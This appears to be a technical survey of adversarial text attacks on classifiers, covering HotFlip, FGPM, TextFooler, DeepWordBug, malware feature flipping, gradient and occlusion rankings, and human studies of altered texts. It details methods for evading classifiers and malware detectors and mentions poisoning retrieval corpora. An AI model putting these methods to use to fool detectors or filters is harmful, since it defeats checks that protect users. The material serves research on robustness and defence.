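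With a beam of ten, HotFlip made the classifier mislabel more than 90% of the stories, even when success required at least 0.9 confidence in the wrong label. With a threshold of 0.5, it changed 4.18% of the characters on average, about eight in a 200-character story. A greedy search, which follows only the best sequence, succeeded less often, especially when the required confidence was high. The two single-letter attacks in the paper's opening examples started from predictions of only 57% and 75% confidence, so most stories probably needed more than one edit.

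Character-level classifiers are vulnerable to such edits because they compute a vector for any string of letters. After HotFlip changed "local" to "loral", the nearest words to the new vector included "moral" and "coral", and "local" was not among the nearest five. A word-level classifier would have treated "loral" as an unknown word.

HotFlip can also attack word-level classifiers, using one-hot vectors for words, but replacing a word can easily change the meaning. Madsen and colleagues note that the attacker must restrict replacements so that the new sentence paraphrases the old one. Ebrahimi and colleagues required the old and new words to have the same part of speech and embeddings with a cosine similarity above 0.8. They also excluded stop words (common function words) and other forms of the same word. Under these rules, one or two replacements fooled a sentiment classifier on only 41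 film reviews, 2% of those it had labelled correctly.

In one of the 41 examples, HotFlip replaced "good" with "terrific" in a scathing review that called *Enigma* "a good name" for such an obtuse film. The shortage of permitted replacements explains the low total as much as any weakness in the score does.

### Scoring synonyms

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Training with Fast Gradient Projection Method*, allowed more synonyms and more replacements per text. Their attack, the Fast Gradient Projection Method (FGPM), works as follows:

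1. For each word in the original text, list as synonyms all words whose embeddings lie within a distance of 0.5. The embeddings have an earlier adjustment that pushes antonyms apart.
2. Compute the cost gradient with respect to each word's embedding.
3. For each synonym, multiply the length of this gradient by the projected distance, which is how far the synonym lies from the old word in the direction of the gradient.
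4. Make the replacement with the largest product anywhere in the text.
5. Stop if the label has changed. Otherwise, return to step 2, replacing at most 25% of the words in total.

The product in step 3 is the signed edit score in another form. Suppose the gradient has length 2 and a synonym lies at distance 0.5, in a direction whose cosine with the gradient is 0.1. Its projected distance is 0.05 and its score is 0.1. A closer synonym, at distance 0.3 with a cosine of 0.5, scores 0.3 and is the better choice. A synonym in the opposite direction to the gradient has a negative projected distance, and using it would lower the estimated cost. Unlike the nearest-word search, FGPM uses distance only to decide which words are eligible.

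Wang and colleagues compared FGPM with two other attacks. One was a version of Papernot and colleagues' sign-matching attack limited to synonyms. The other, by Kuleshov and colleagues, runs the classifier on every candidate synonym to measure each one's effect. The table gives the classifier's accuracy in percent on 200 texts from each collection.

| Data and classifier | No attack | Matching signs | Measuring each synonym | FGPM |
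|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG's News, CNN | 87.5 | 72.0 | 45.5 | 37.5 |
| AG's News, LSTM | 90.5 | 61.5 | 35.0 | 31.0 |
| DBpedia, CNN | 99.5 | 80.5 | 52.0 | 40.0 |
| DBpedia, LSTM | 99.0 | 77.0 | 49.0 | 45.5 |
| Yahoo! Answers, CNN | 71.5 | 38.0 | 21.5 | 6.0 |
| Yahoo! Answers, LSTM | 72.5 | 43.0 | 19.5 | 17.0 |

In these six cases and three more with a bidirectional LSTM, FGPM left accuracy 26 to 40.5 points lower than sign matching did. This is good evidence that the magnitudes are useful, though it doesn't show exactly how. FGPM uses them to choose both the synonym and the position. Sign matching doesn't rank positions, so part of its disadvantage may come from editing words in a poor order.

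FGPM also did better than the attack that measures each synonym's effect. An estimate can't be more accurate than a measurement, so other differences between the attacks probably explain this. Still, the result suggests that an attacker loses little by estimating these effects when the replacements are close synonyms, which require only short steps in embedding space.

Against the LSTM on AG's News, FGPM took 29 seconds to attack all 200 texts, compared with 643 seconds for measuring each synonym. Sign matching took 1,676 seconds because it needed many more steps. The strongest attack in the comparison, a genetic algorithm, lowered accuracy to 26.5%, compared with 31% for FGPM, but took about 13 hours.

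### Training classifiers on altered texts

A fast attack is useful for adversarial training because the defender has to generate new altered texts as the classifier changes. Ebrahimi and colleagues trained with a quicker version of HotFlip, which takes the highest-scoring replacements from a single backward pass and makes them all at once, changing 20% of the characters. They then attacked the trained classifiers with the full beam search, using only replacements.

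| Added to the training data | Error on clean texts | HotFlip's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8.27% | 98.16% |
| Texts altered by a black-box attack | 8.60% | 95.63% |
| Noise in the character embeddings | 8.03% | 87.43% |
| Texts altered by HotFlip | 7.65% | 69.32% |

The embedding noise, adapted from a method by Miyato and colleagues, also uses the gradient, but it produces vectors that don't correspond to any text. Training on real edits gave better protection against real edits and also lowered the error on clean texts. HotFlip had an advantage in this comparison because it generated both the training texts and the test attacks. The attack still fooled the best-protected classifier more than two-thirds of the time. Ebrahimi and colleagues attribute this mainly to the beam search, which makes the test attack stronger than the one used in training.

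Wang and colleagues had much better results with synonyms. They trained classifiers on FGPM's altered texts and added a penalty for any difference between the classifier's raw outputs on the original and altered versions. On AG's News, this raised the CNN's accuracy against FGPM from 37.5% to 88.0%. Its accuracy against the genetic algorithm, which they had not used in training, rose from 30.0% to 88.0%. Accuracy on the full set of clean texts fell only from 92.3% to 91.8%.

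Without the penalty, accuracy under FGPM was 78.0%. With TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that works well for images, it was only 40.0%, barely better than with no protection.

Synonym attacks are probably easier to defend against than character edits, because each word has a short, fixed list of replacements and training can cover a large share of them. These tests used only synonym attacks, so the results don't show whether the trained classifiers also resist misspellings.

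### The same problem with binary features

Some malware detectors also take inputs that an attacker can't change by small steps. In *Adversarial Deep Learning for Robust Detection of Binary Encoded Malware* (2018), Al-Dujaili, Huang and colleagues studied a network whose input was 22,761 ones and zeros, each recording whether a program contained a particular Windows function call. To keep an altered program working, they allowed changes from 0 to 1 but not from 1 to 0.

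They adapted the gradient in four ways, each with 50 steps. Two take repeated FGSM steps through the values between 0 and 1 and then round the result. One of these rounds at a fixed threshold. The other draws a random threshold for each feature, so a value of 0.7 has a 70% chance of becoming 1, as *Evaluating the robustness of adversarial defenses in malware detection systems* (2025) explains. The third skips the intermediate values and, at each step, flips every feature whose useful derivative is at least the root mean square of all the derivatives. The fourth flips only the feature with the largest useful derivative, so it resembles HotFlip with a greedy search.

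The table shows the percentage of malicious test programs that evaded detection. Each row is a network trained against a different attack.

| Network trained on | Sign steps, fixed rounding | Sign steps, random rounding | Flip all large derivatives | Flip the largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered programs | 99.7 | 99.7 | 99.7 | 41.7 |
| Sign steps, fixed rounding | 6.4 | 21.1 | 7.3 | 27.4 |
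| Sign steps, random rounding | 7.0 | 5.9 | 5.9 | 6.8 |
| Flip all large derivatives | 39.6 | 17.8 | 7.6 | 10.9 |
| Flip the largest | 99.5 | 99.5 | 91.8 | 7.9 |

Against the unprotected network, the sign steps look much stronger than flipping one feature at a time, but they could change thousands of features, while the one-at-a-time method could change at most 50. Each sign step was 0.02, so 50 steps could take any feature from 0 to 1 if its derivative stayed positive, however small it was. The results don't show which method is more effective per change, which matters more to someone who can edit only a few words. *Effectiveness of Adversarial Examples and Defenses for Malware Classification* (2019) also found iterated sign steps the most effective for evasion, and found that the rounding scheme made little difference.

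Rounding mattered much more in training. The network trained with random rounding was the only one that resisted all four attacks. Al-Dujaili and colleagues attribute this to variety, since the network saw about four times as many distinct malicious inputs as in ordinary training. Flipping only the feature with the largest derivative added hardly any variety. Discarding the magnitudes can therefore help a defender, because the altered examples don't all change the same few features. However, an attack by Grosse and colleagues still succeeded 35.0% of the time, and the network flagged 11.8% of harmless programs, up from 8.2%.

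### Checking the estimate against real replacements

HotFlip and FGPM assume that the gradient at the current text predicts the effect of a complete replacement. For "flim", the gradient correctly predicted the direction of the change but not its size.

Gil, Chai and colleagues (2019), in *White-to-Black*, point out that HotFlip's choice may be wrong, and they tested a remedy called HotFlip+, which uses the gradient to make a shortlist of edits and then runs the classifier on them. They attacked a toxic-comment classifier and counted the character replacements needed to change its prediction. The second column of figures leaves out the roughly 15% of comments that consist mostly of repeated profanities.

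| Method | All comments | Without repeated profanities |
|---|---|---|
| Random replacements | 56.0 | 24.57 |
| HotFlip, greedy | 13.8 | 2.24 |
| HotFlip, beam of ten | 4.5 | 2.16 |
| HotFlip+ | 3.2 | 1.66 |

Using the gradient alone required less than a tenth as many replacements as random selection for ordinary comments. Measuring the shortlisted edits required about a quarter fewer replacements than the beam of ten. HotFlip+ took 2.8 times as long per comment, so whether the check is worthwhile depends on whether the attacker is short of edits or computing time.

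Su, Nakov and Cardie (2024), in *Corpus Poisoning via Approximate Greedy Gradient Descent*, compared the estimated and true rankings of replacement tokens for transformers that match passages to search queries. The token with the best estimate was the best replacement only 9% of the time, but the best replacement was among the ten highest-ranked tokens 58% of the time. A random shortlist of ten from a vocabulary of 32,500 would contain it about 0.03% of the time. The estimate is therefore much better for making a shortlist than for making the final choice, and ten extra forward passes are enough to find the best token on the shortlist.

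Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026), in *ADAPT*, found a weaker relationship in the language model Gemma 2 2B. They were searching for short texts that strongly activate particular internal features, to learn what those features represent. They sampled replacements from the 1,024 tokens with the best estimates and measured the results. Replacements near the top of this list were hardly more likely to be improvements than those near the bottom, but the top accounted for a disproportionate share of the total improvement because a few of its tokens were exceptionally good.

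When Cardoso and colleagues instead sampled tokens that the model itself considered likely, many of the replacements that helped had very poor gradient estimates. Most of the tokens with the worst estimates were punctuation and formatting marks, whose benefit the gradient apparently underestimates. A shortlist based on the gradient would have left them out, and rechecking only covers tokens on the shortlist. ADAPT therefore takes some of its candidates from the gradient and others from the model's own predictions.

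According to *GlitchMiner* (2024), AutoPrompt, which searches for useful prompts, also tests many candidates with forward passes at each step to compensate for inaccurate gradients. Researchers have also used gradient-guided token searches to test the safeguards of chat models.

A misleading gradient can also make a classifier look more robust than it is. *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable* (2020) describes a way to alter a sentiment classifier so that its gradient points to the first word of the text. HotFlip then usually wasted its first replacement on that word. Before the change, one replacement was enough for 31.7% of texts; afterwards, a similar share (31.4%) needed two. In another version, the gradient pointed to stop words, and HotFlip tried all of those before the important words. An attacker who measured the effect of each edit would have noticed that these replacements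 did little.

### Measurements inside transformers

Interpretability researchers use the same kind of estimate to find which parts of a model cause its behaviour. In activation patching, they replace one internal activation with its value from a different input, run the rest of the model, and measure how the output changes. Attribution patching estimates this change by multiplying the difference between the two activation values by the gradient. This is the signed edit score applied to an internal activation instead of a token, so comparing attribution patching with activation patching shows how well a linear estimate predicts the effect of a full replacement.

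Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, made this comparison on eight transformers, using 100 pairs of sentences in which two names swap roles. For one set of components in GPT-2 Large, the correlation between gradient-based estimates and true effects was 0.006. Replacing the gradient with coefficients from layer-wise relevance propagation raised it to 0.956. Liang and colleagues had suggested this technique for finding influential phrases but did not test it. The result supports their suggestion, although it concerns internal components and a different type of network.

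The estimate does much better in some models than in others. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.946 for the robot-control model GR00T N1.7, but for another, π0.5, the correlation was only 0.089, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. *Every Token Leaves a Ripple in the Stream of Thought* (2026) tested a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, by gradually removing one token's internal representation at a single layer and measuring the fall in the log-probability of the answer. The median effect stayed within about 10% of the estimate, but the test covered only eight solutions to maths problems, and a median can hide large errors for individual tokens.

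Researchers have also tested whether layer normalisation, which rescales the activations in a transformer, causes the errors in these estimates. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) describes a version of GPT-2 Small without layer normalisation, but the estimates were no more accurate for that model.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, trace most of the error to the way the rest of the network responds to the change. Let δ be the change in an activation, M the output being measured, ∇M its gradient, and H the matrix of its second derivatives. The true effect is

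∇M · δ + ½ δᵀHδ + a remainder

Attribution patching keeps only the first term of the Taylor expansion. Zhang and Wang divide the size of the second term by the size of the first to get a reliability score. The estimate is usually accurate when the score is close to 0, but when it is close to 1, the omitted second term is about as large as the estimate and could cancel it. They found that the curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times that of the component itself, with almost no correlation between the two. Correcting the estimate with the component's own curvature produced errors above 750%, worse than with no correction.

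Including the full second term works better. For large changes, Zhang and Wang divide the replacement into several steps and recompute both terms at each step. Using five steps reduced the error by up to 82% on the language model Llama-3.1-8B.

The "flim" edit shows why adding a second-order term may not be enough. If the log-odds were exactly linear, that term would be about 0.64 for the cost on Film, nearly nine times the first-order estimate of 0.073. The two terms sum to 0.71, which is closer to the true rise of 4.6 but still far below it.

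This correction is of little use to an attacker checking a particular replacement, because it takes one forward and two backward passes, while running the classifier on the altered text gives the exact cost in a single forward pass.

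## Finding important words with and without gradients

To find influential words without a gradient, an attacker can blank or delete one word at a time, rerun the classifier, and record how much its confidence changes. This test, called occlusion, needs only the classifier's outputs, so it works in a black-box attack. It also measures the effect of removing a word, which the gradient can only estimate. However, it takes one query per word, and the classifier may give odd results on a text with a gap in it.

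### Blanking words one at a time

Liang and colleagues built a black-box version of TextFool on this test. It replaces each word in turn with spaces of equal length, so all the other characters stay in place. Shifting them can change the label a character-level network assigns. A word-level network probably ignores extra spaces, in which case blanking a word is the same as deleting it. A black-box attacker doesn't know which kind of network is the target, so the same rule has to work for both.

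The description of the television drama about Edward VIII has 70 words, so it produces 70 test texts. Blanking "television" lowered the network's confidence in Film by 42.2 percentage points, and blanking "British" lowered it by 26.9. These were the two largest drops, so the two words became the HSPs. Both are also in the longer HSP found using the gradient.

To find a class's HTPs, Liang and colleagues blank each word of every training text in the class, one at a time. They keep the word in each text that changes the classifier's confidence most, then count which of these words occur most often. The attacker therefore needs the training texts and a numerical confidence for each query. If the classifier had returned only a label, the attacker would have learned nothing from blanking "television", because the label stayed Film.

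### The scores in DeepWordBug and TextFooler

Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers*, tried four scores for choosing the tokens that their attack, DeepWordBug, misspells:

- Replace-1 is the fall in the prediction score when a special "unknown" token replaces the token.
- Temporal Head compares the text up to and including the token with the text that stops just before it.
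- Temporal Tail compares the text from the token onwards with the text that starts just after it.
- The Combined score adds the Head score to a multiple of the Tail score.

For "not" in "the food was not good", the Head score compares "the food was not" with "the food was". The Tail score compares "not good" with "good", so it picks up the reversal of meaning that the Head score misses.

Replace-1 is particularly well suited to attacking a word-level classifier because replacing a word with the unknown token usually has the same effect as misspelling it.

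TextFooler, the attack by Jin and colleagues, scores words without gradients by deleting each one in turn and checking how the model's prediction changes. If the label stays the same, the word's score is the fall in confidence in that label. If the label changes, the score also includes the rise in confidence in the new label. Suppose deleting a word takes a review from 60% Positive to 30% Positive, with Negative rising from 40% to 70%. The label changes, so the score is 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6. TextFooler then removes stop words from the ranking.

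To test the ranking, Jin and colleagues changed the same share of words but chose them at random. BERT's accuracy under attack rose from 11.5% to 68.3% on film reviews and from 12.5% to 80.8% on AG's News, so the choice of words matters when the number of edits is fixed. The team did not try a gradient ranking, so the experiment doesn't show whether deletion finds better words than the gradient would.

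### The cost of one query per word

Occlusion takes one forward pass for the original text and another for each word, so a review of 215 words takes 216 passes. By contrast, a single backward pass gives the gradient for every word.

Ranking often takes only a small share of an attack's queries, though. Against BERT, TextFooler averaged 1,134 queries per IMDB review, and the reviews averaged 215 words. About a fifth of the queries were therefore used for ranking, and most of the rest for testing synonyms. For film reviews of 20 words, ranking's share was about 12%.

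Liang and colleagues reported that finding the HTPs for all 14 DBpedia classes took 116 hours with gradients and 107 hours with occlusion. This is surprising, because DBpedia descriptions average about 54 words by Gao and colleagues' count. If a backward pass takes one to two times as long as a forward pass, occlusion should have taken about 18 to 27 times as long as the gradient method. Liang and colleagues don't explain the times. They may have run the blanked texts in large batches, or spent extra time storing the 70,980 derivatives for each text. The figures are therefore poor evidence that occlusion is generally as fast as backpropagation.

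### How far TextFool's two phrase lists agree

Liang and colleagues found that about 80% of the HTPs were the same with both methods. For product reviews, the top-ten lists shared seven words for Positive and eight for Negative:

| Label | Found by both | Gradient only | Occlusion only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | great, easy, good, excellent, best, nice, love | not, awesome, pleased | and, no, well |
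| Negative | not, problem, no, problems, slow, annoying, flaw, little | too, useless | 't, bit |

Each method also missed words that worked in attacks. Occlusion missed "disappointed" and "terrible" as Negative HTPs for product reviews, while the gradient missed "beautiful" and "charming" as Positive HTPs for film reviews. Occlusion may have missed some words because only one word is counted per text. If a review contains both "terrible" and "not", only one of them can be counted.

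The overlap is weaker evidence for gradient magnitude than it looks. Both methods count words over a whole class, which favours common words, so their lists would partly agree even if their rankings within each text were very different. Liang and colleagues say only that the HSPs for individual texts were often the same. They also don't compare how often attacks succeeded with each list.

### Gradient rankings in attacks

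Gao and colleagues compared DeepWordBug with an attack that ranked tokens by the size of the gradient and then misspelled them the same way. They used eight text collections and allowed an edit distance of up to 30. The table shows the average fall in accuracy as a percentage of the original accuracy.

| Ranking | Word-level LSTM | Character-level CNN |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 6.8 | 11.0 |
| Gradient size | 21.0 | 22.1 |
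| Replace-1 | 63.0 | 48.6 |
| Temporal Head | 44.4 | 11.1 |
| Temporal Tail | 68.1 | 31.8 |
| Combined | 64.4 | 30.4 |

The published average relative fall in accuracy for the gradient against the LSTM, 16.5%, is wrong. On AG's News, accuracy fell from 90.5% to 48.5%, a relative fall of about 46%, but the paper lists 10.13%, the same figure as in the row below. Correcting this raises the average to 21.0%.

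Gao and colleagues conclude that the gradient is probably not a good measure of a token's importance. Their results support only the narrower claim that the gradient's size alone is a poor guide to the effect of a misspelling. A fairer test of the gradient would have used the signed edit score for replacing each word with the unknown token.

The results also vary between collections. On the Enron collection of spam and ordinary email, the gradient worked better than all four DeepWordBug scores against the character-level CNN, but worse than random selection against the LSTM. On AG's News, random misspellings lowered the LSTM's accuracy by only 1.2 points, which is puzzling because the stories average 41 words, so 30 edits could misspell nearly three-quarters of a story.

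Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020) made a better-controlled comparison in *Searching for a Search Method*. They kept the permitted replacements the same and changed only the order in which the attack tried the words. The gradient method ranked words by the length of the gradient for each word's embedding. Of the other ranking methods, masking replaced the word with an unknown token, as Replace-1 does, and deletion removed it.

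They tested 15 combinations of classifier, data and source of replacements. The rankings differed most when the replacements came from HowNet, a database of word meanings. The table gives the percentage of successful attacks in those cases. SNLI consists of sentence pairs, and the classifier has to judge whether the second follows from the first.

| Classifier and data | Masking | Deletion | Gradient length | Random order | PWWS |
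|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, Yelp | 92.3 | 91.9 | 77.6 | 72.3 | 95.1 |
| BERT, film reviews | 53.6 | 53.6 | 56.6 | 48.8 | 73.6 |
| BERT, SNLI | 85.1 | 84.8 | 68.4 | 82.6 | 86.9 |
| LSTM, Yelp | 95.2 | 95.2 | 90.0 | 88.3 | 97.3 |
| LSTM, film reviews | 81.0 | 80.2 | 76.6 | 68.0 | 86.2 |

Yoo and colleagues say that masking and deletion matched or beat the gradient in 12 of the 15 combinations. In their figures, masking did so in 12, but deletion did so in only nine. The gradient beat random order in 12 combinations, tied in one and lost in two. Its worst result was on SNLI, where it was 14.2 points behind random order, and they don't explain why. With the other two sources of replacements, masking and the gradient were never more than 2.2 points apart.

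Random order did much better here than in Jin and colleagues' experiment because the search could continue until it had tried every word. A poor ranking then mainly leads to unnecessary edits, and the attack may still succeed. Jin and colleagues limited the share of words that could change, so each poor choice left the attack with fewer edits.

The gradient ranking also needed fewer queries. Against BERT on Yelp, with replacements taken from word embeddings, masking and the gradient each succeeded 33.2% of the time, but masking took 187 queries per successful attack, compared with 55 for the gradient.

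PWWS is the only ranking in the table that takes account of the available replacements, as the last column shows. It multiplies the effect of masking a word by the largest gain available from replacing it. Against BERT on film reviews, this raised the success rate from 53.6% to 73.6% but increased the number of queries from 58 to 205.

### Sensitivity and contribution

The length of the gradient measures sensitivity, or how quickly the classifier's score would change if the word's embedding moved. Deletion is closer to measuring contribution, or how much of the current score depends on the word. Suppose the score is 3a + 0.5b, and a text has a = 0.1 and b = 4. The score is six times as sensitive to a as to b, but setting a to zero lowers it by only 0.3, while setting b to zero lowers it by 2.

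In a linear model like this one, multiplying the gradient by the input gives each input's exact contribution. For a word, this product is the dot product of the gradient and the word's embedding, which is a first-order estimate of how far the score would fall if the embedding were all zeros. Unlike the length of the gradient, the product can be positive or negative, and with one-hot characters it doesn't depend on characters that are absent from the text.

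Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) also estimates contributions, but doesn't rely on the gradient at a single point. At each step back through the network, it divides a unit's share of the label's score among the units in the layer below, in proportion to what each contributed to its value. If a unit's value of 2 came from contributions of +3 and −1, and its share of the score is 4, the two units below receive +6 and −2. LRP takes one forward and one backward pass, as computing the gradient does.

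*Explaining Recurrent Neural Network Predictions in Sentiment Analysis* (Arras, Montavon and colleagues, 2017) compared LRP with the squared length of the gradient. The classifier was an LSTM that sorted sentences from film reviews into five classes, from very negative to very positive. For the label "very positive", the ten words with the largest gradients included "broken-down", "lackadaisical" and "mournfully", while LRP's top ten included "funnier", "charm" and "gorgeous". Both lists also included "wall".

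They then deleted up to five words from each of 1,849 sentences by setting the words' embeddings to zero. In sentences that the LSTM had classified correctly, they deleted the highest-ranked words first, which should lower accuracy. In misclassified sentences, they deleted the lowest-ranked words first, which should raise accuracy if the ranking identifies words that oppose the correct label. LRP worked best in both tests, and the gradient did worse than random deletion in the second. The words with the smallest gradients were mostly irrelevant words such as "of" and "into", and deleting them changed little.

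In *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations*, Arras, Osman and colleagues (2019) repeated the test with more methods and up to three deletions per sentence. The table rescales the change in accuracy so that random deletion scores 0 and occlusion, measured by the change in probability, scores 100.

| Ranking | Highest-ranked words deleted first | Lowest-ranked words deleted first |
|---|---|---|
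| Squared gradient length | 35 | −18 |
| Gradient times input | 66 | 31 |
| LRP | 97 | 49 |
| Occlusion | 100 | 100 |

Occlusion had an advantage because it ranks words by almost the same operation that the test then performs. This doesn't affect the comparison between the two gradient methods, which use the same derivatives. Multiplying by the input nearly doubled the effect in correctly classified sentences. Gradient magnitude therefore carries some information about which words support a label, but an attacker can get more from the same backward pass by multiplying the gradient by the input.

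LRP's result depends on how it handles an LSTM's gates, which multiply one signal by another. The version in the table gives the whole share to the signal and none to the gate. Three other versions, which divide the share between the signal and the gate, scored between −3 and 15 when the highest-ranked words were deleted first.

### Why blanked text can mislead

A classifier may never have seen a text with a missing word during training, so its response to one may not show how it uses that word in a normal text. Arras and colleagues demonstrated this in 2019 with a task whose correct explanation is known. They trained 50 tiny LSTMs to read a list of numbers, two of them marked, and subtract the second marked number from the first, so only the marked numbers matter. Gradient times input assigned them 98.3% of the total importance and LRP 99.3%, but occlusion assigned them only 25.4%, probably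 because the training lists always had two marked numbers and blanking one left an input unlike any of them.

This matters more to an attacker who plans to replace the word with a synonym than to one who plans to delete or misspell it, because deleting or misspelling the word leaves a similar gap in the finished text and a synonym leaves none.

Occlusion can also miss words that duplicate each other's effect. Suppose "great" and "excellent" each add 4 to a review's log-odds of being Positive, and nothing else affects the score, so the classifier is 99.97% confident. Blanking either word lowers its confidence by less than two points, so both look unimportant, but blanking both lowers it to 50%. Testing words one at a time misses this joint effect, although measuring the change in log-odds instead of confidence would help in this example.

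Researchers who test explanations of language models face the same difficulties. They commonly measure comprehensiveness, the fall in the model's output after removing the tokens that an explanation ranks highest, and sufficiency, the fall after keeping only those tokens. *Gender Bias in Explainability* (2025) warns that removing whole tokens tests the model on inputs it is unlikely to receive in real use. *Noiser* (2025) adds that the standard measures treat all removed tokens equally, however much their importance scores differ.

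Both papers use a softer version that randomly sets part of each token's embedding to zero, in proportion to the token's importance. In the comprehensiveness test, a token with an importance of 0.8 loses about 80% of its embedding's components. A partly erased embedding still doesn't correspond to any word.

*Evaluating LLMs Robustness in Less Resourced Languages with Proxy Models* (2025), a paper on attacks, also warns that both word omission and simple gradient rankings can misrepresent what a model relies on. Removing or masking tokens is still a common test. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) masks more and more of the highest-ranked tokens and averages the change in the prediction, and *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) includes a deletion test on six models.

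*Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) applied a masking test to gradient times input on the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. A ranking scores well if masking its top tokens disrupts the prediction and restoring them recovers it. The overall score is the recovery figure minus the disruption figure. Gradient times input scored 29.2 on reading comprehension, 8.7 on factual knowledge and 1.7 on IMDB film reviews. The film review score may be low partly because a long review usually expresses its opinion many times, so the model can still recognise it after losing the most important words.

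## Whether altered texts keep their meaning and escape notice

An attack succeeds only if the classifier's new label is wrong. In an example from Ebrahimi and colleagues, "this was a good movie" becomes "this was a bad movie", so a classifier that changes its label from Positive to Negative is correct. A success rate that counts every changed label includes correct answers as well as errors, and someone has to read the altered texts to separate them.

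### Why an edit count does not protect the label

Xu and colleagues list four requirements for an adversarial text: it must fool the classifier, resemble the original, read naturally and keep its correct label. For images, resemblance normally guarantees the correct label. If no pixel changes by more than a small ε, a panda still looks like a panda. An attacker using FGSM can therefore change every pixel by the full ε without considering what the picture shows.

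Limiting the number of edits does not guarantee that a text keeps its meaning, because a single word can determine the label. Replacing "film" with "movie" in a review is one edit, but so is replacing "amazing" with "awful." An attacker limited to one word could also change the year in a passage that a question-answering system has to read. Xu and colleagues point out that attacking text would be trivial if edits that change the meaning counted as successes.

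Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, group the possible constraints on altered text under meaning, grammar, overlap with the original characters, and suspicion. Their example is the line "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?" Changing "summer's" to "winter's" alters the meaning, and changing "compare" to "compares" breaks the grammar. Writing "5umm3r's" reduces the character overlap, and "Am I gonna compare thee" would make a reader suspect tampering.

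The attacker's purpose determines which constraints matter. Someone trying to fool a plagiarism checker needs correct grammar, while someone distributing a pirated document doesn't need to hide the edits from its readers, who already know about them. An edit that preserves the meaning can still change the correct label. Replacing "why" with "wherefore" could do this for a classifier that separates modern from older English.

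### The student study of TextFool

Liang and colleagues tested their altered texts on 23 students who knew nothing about the project. Each student classified 20 texts, without knowing which half were altered, and marked any place they thought was altered. Their accuracy was 94.2% on the originals and 94.8% on the altered texts. They marked 240 places, of which 12 matched one of the 594 actual changes, so 5.0% of the marks were right and the students found 2.0% of the changes.

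The students evidently did little better than guessing at finding the edits. Each altered text had about 2.6 changes. If each change were one word in a text of 54 words, the average length of a DBpedia description, marking words at random in all 20 texts would be right about 2.4% of the time. The actual rate for guessing would be higher because some changes were whole phrases.

The classification result is weaker evidence. Each accuracy figure comes from about 230 answers, so the figures differ by only one or two answers, and the study could easily have missed a real drop of three points. The altered texts also seem to come from the 26 published cases, which Liang and colleagues list as the material for this experiment too, and half of those cases are versions of a single description. Encyclopedia topics are easy to recognise, and a person edited each altered text, so we can infer little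 from this result about automated edits, or about reviews in which one word can reverse the opinion.

Asking students for a text's topic also fails to reveal whether an insertion has made the text false, which is the main damage it can do. Liang and colleagues require the meaning to stay the same and the text to remain easy to classify, but the students' answers test only the second condition. The invented claim that the Lionceau aircraft appeared in a film makes the description false without changing its topic. Choosing a claim that no web search can disprove only makes the falsehood harder to detect. The falsehood matters in an encyclopedia, though it may not matter to a spammer, whose advertisement still reaches its readers.

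### The crowd study of HotFlip

Ebrahimi and colleagues ran a larger test with paid crowd workers. They took 600 news stories that their classifier had labelled correctly, 150 from each class, and altered half of them with HotFlip's character edits until the classifier mislabelled them. At least three workers classified each story. The workers' median accuracy was 87.49% on the clean stories and 85.71% on the altered ones.

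This is better evidence that character edits preserve the topic, since an algorithm chose the edits and there were 300 altered stories. HotFlip also could not turn a word into another vocabulary word, so most edits left misspellings that a reader could undo. But the workers only classified the stories, which doesn't test whether the edits escape notice. A reader who understands "moop" as "mood" will still see the misspelling.

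### How the question affects ratings of synonyms

Two teams obtained quite different ratings for TextFooler, the black-box synonym attack. Jin and colleagues, who designed it, had two judges rate 100 altered film-review sentences and 100 altered sentence pairs from SNLI. The judges' labels for the original and altered versions agreed in 92% of the reviews and 85% of the pairs. The altered reviews averaged 0.91 for similarity to the originals and the altered pairs 0.86, on a scale where "similar" counts as 1, "ambiguous" as 0.5 and "dissimilar" as 0. Grammar ratings for the reviews fell only from 4.22 to 4.01 out of 5.

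Morris and colleagues object that people may call two sentences similar just because they share most of their words. They asked judges to rate how strongly they agreed that the changes preserved the meaning, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and proposed a minimum average of 4. TextFooler scored 3.28, and GeneticAttack, which searches for synonyms with a genetic algorithm, scored 2.70. One of TextFooler's edits turned "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" into "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". Judges who saw a mix of real and altered film-review sentences told them apart 69.2% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

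### Success rates under stricter checks

Morris and colleagues then built TFAdjusted, which keeps TextFooler's search but tightens the checks. The embeddings of the original and replacement words must have a cosine similarity of at least 0.9, and those of the original and altered texts must reach 0.98. They chose both thresholds from human ratings. A grammar checker also rejects any text with new errors. The table shows attacks on BERT, with success rates in percent. The last column gives results for TFAdjusted without the word-similarity check.

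| Data | Meaning rating, TextFooler | Meaning rating, TFAdjusted | Success, TextFooler | Success, TFAdjusted | TFAdjusted without word check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 3.41 | 4.06 | 85.0 | 13.9 | 87.1 |
| Yelp | 3.05 | 3.94 | 93.2 | 5.3 | 74.6 |
| Film-review sentences | 3.37 | 4.18 | 86.6 | 10.6 | 52.9 |
| SNLI | not rated | not rated | 94.5 | 7.2 | 69.8 |
| MultiNLI | not rated | not rated | 95.1 | 14.8 | 82.7 |

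The success rates fell by 71 to 88 percentage points, mostly because of the word-similarity check. Removing the grammar checker raised success by less than two points. A more thorough search hardly helped. On the film-review sentences, GeneticAttack's search succeeded 12.0% of the time under the same strict checks, compared with 10.6% for TextFooler's, but needed more than 160 times as many queries. HotFlip's word replacements also rarely succeeded under similar restrictions.

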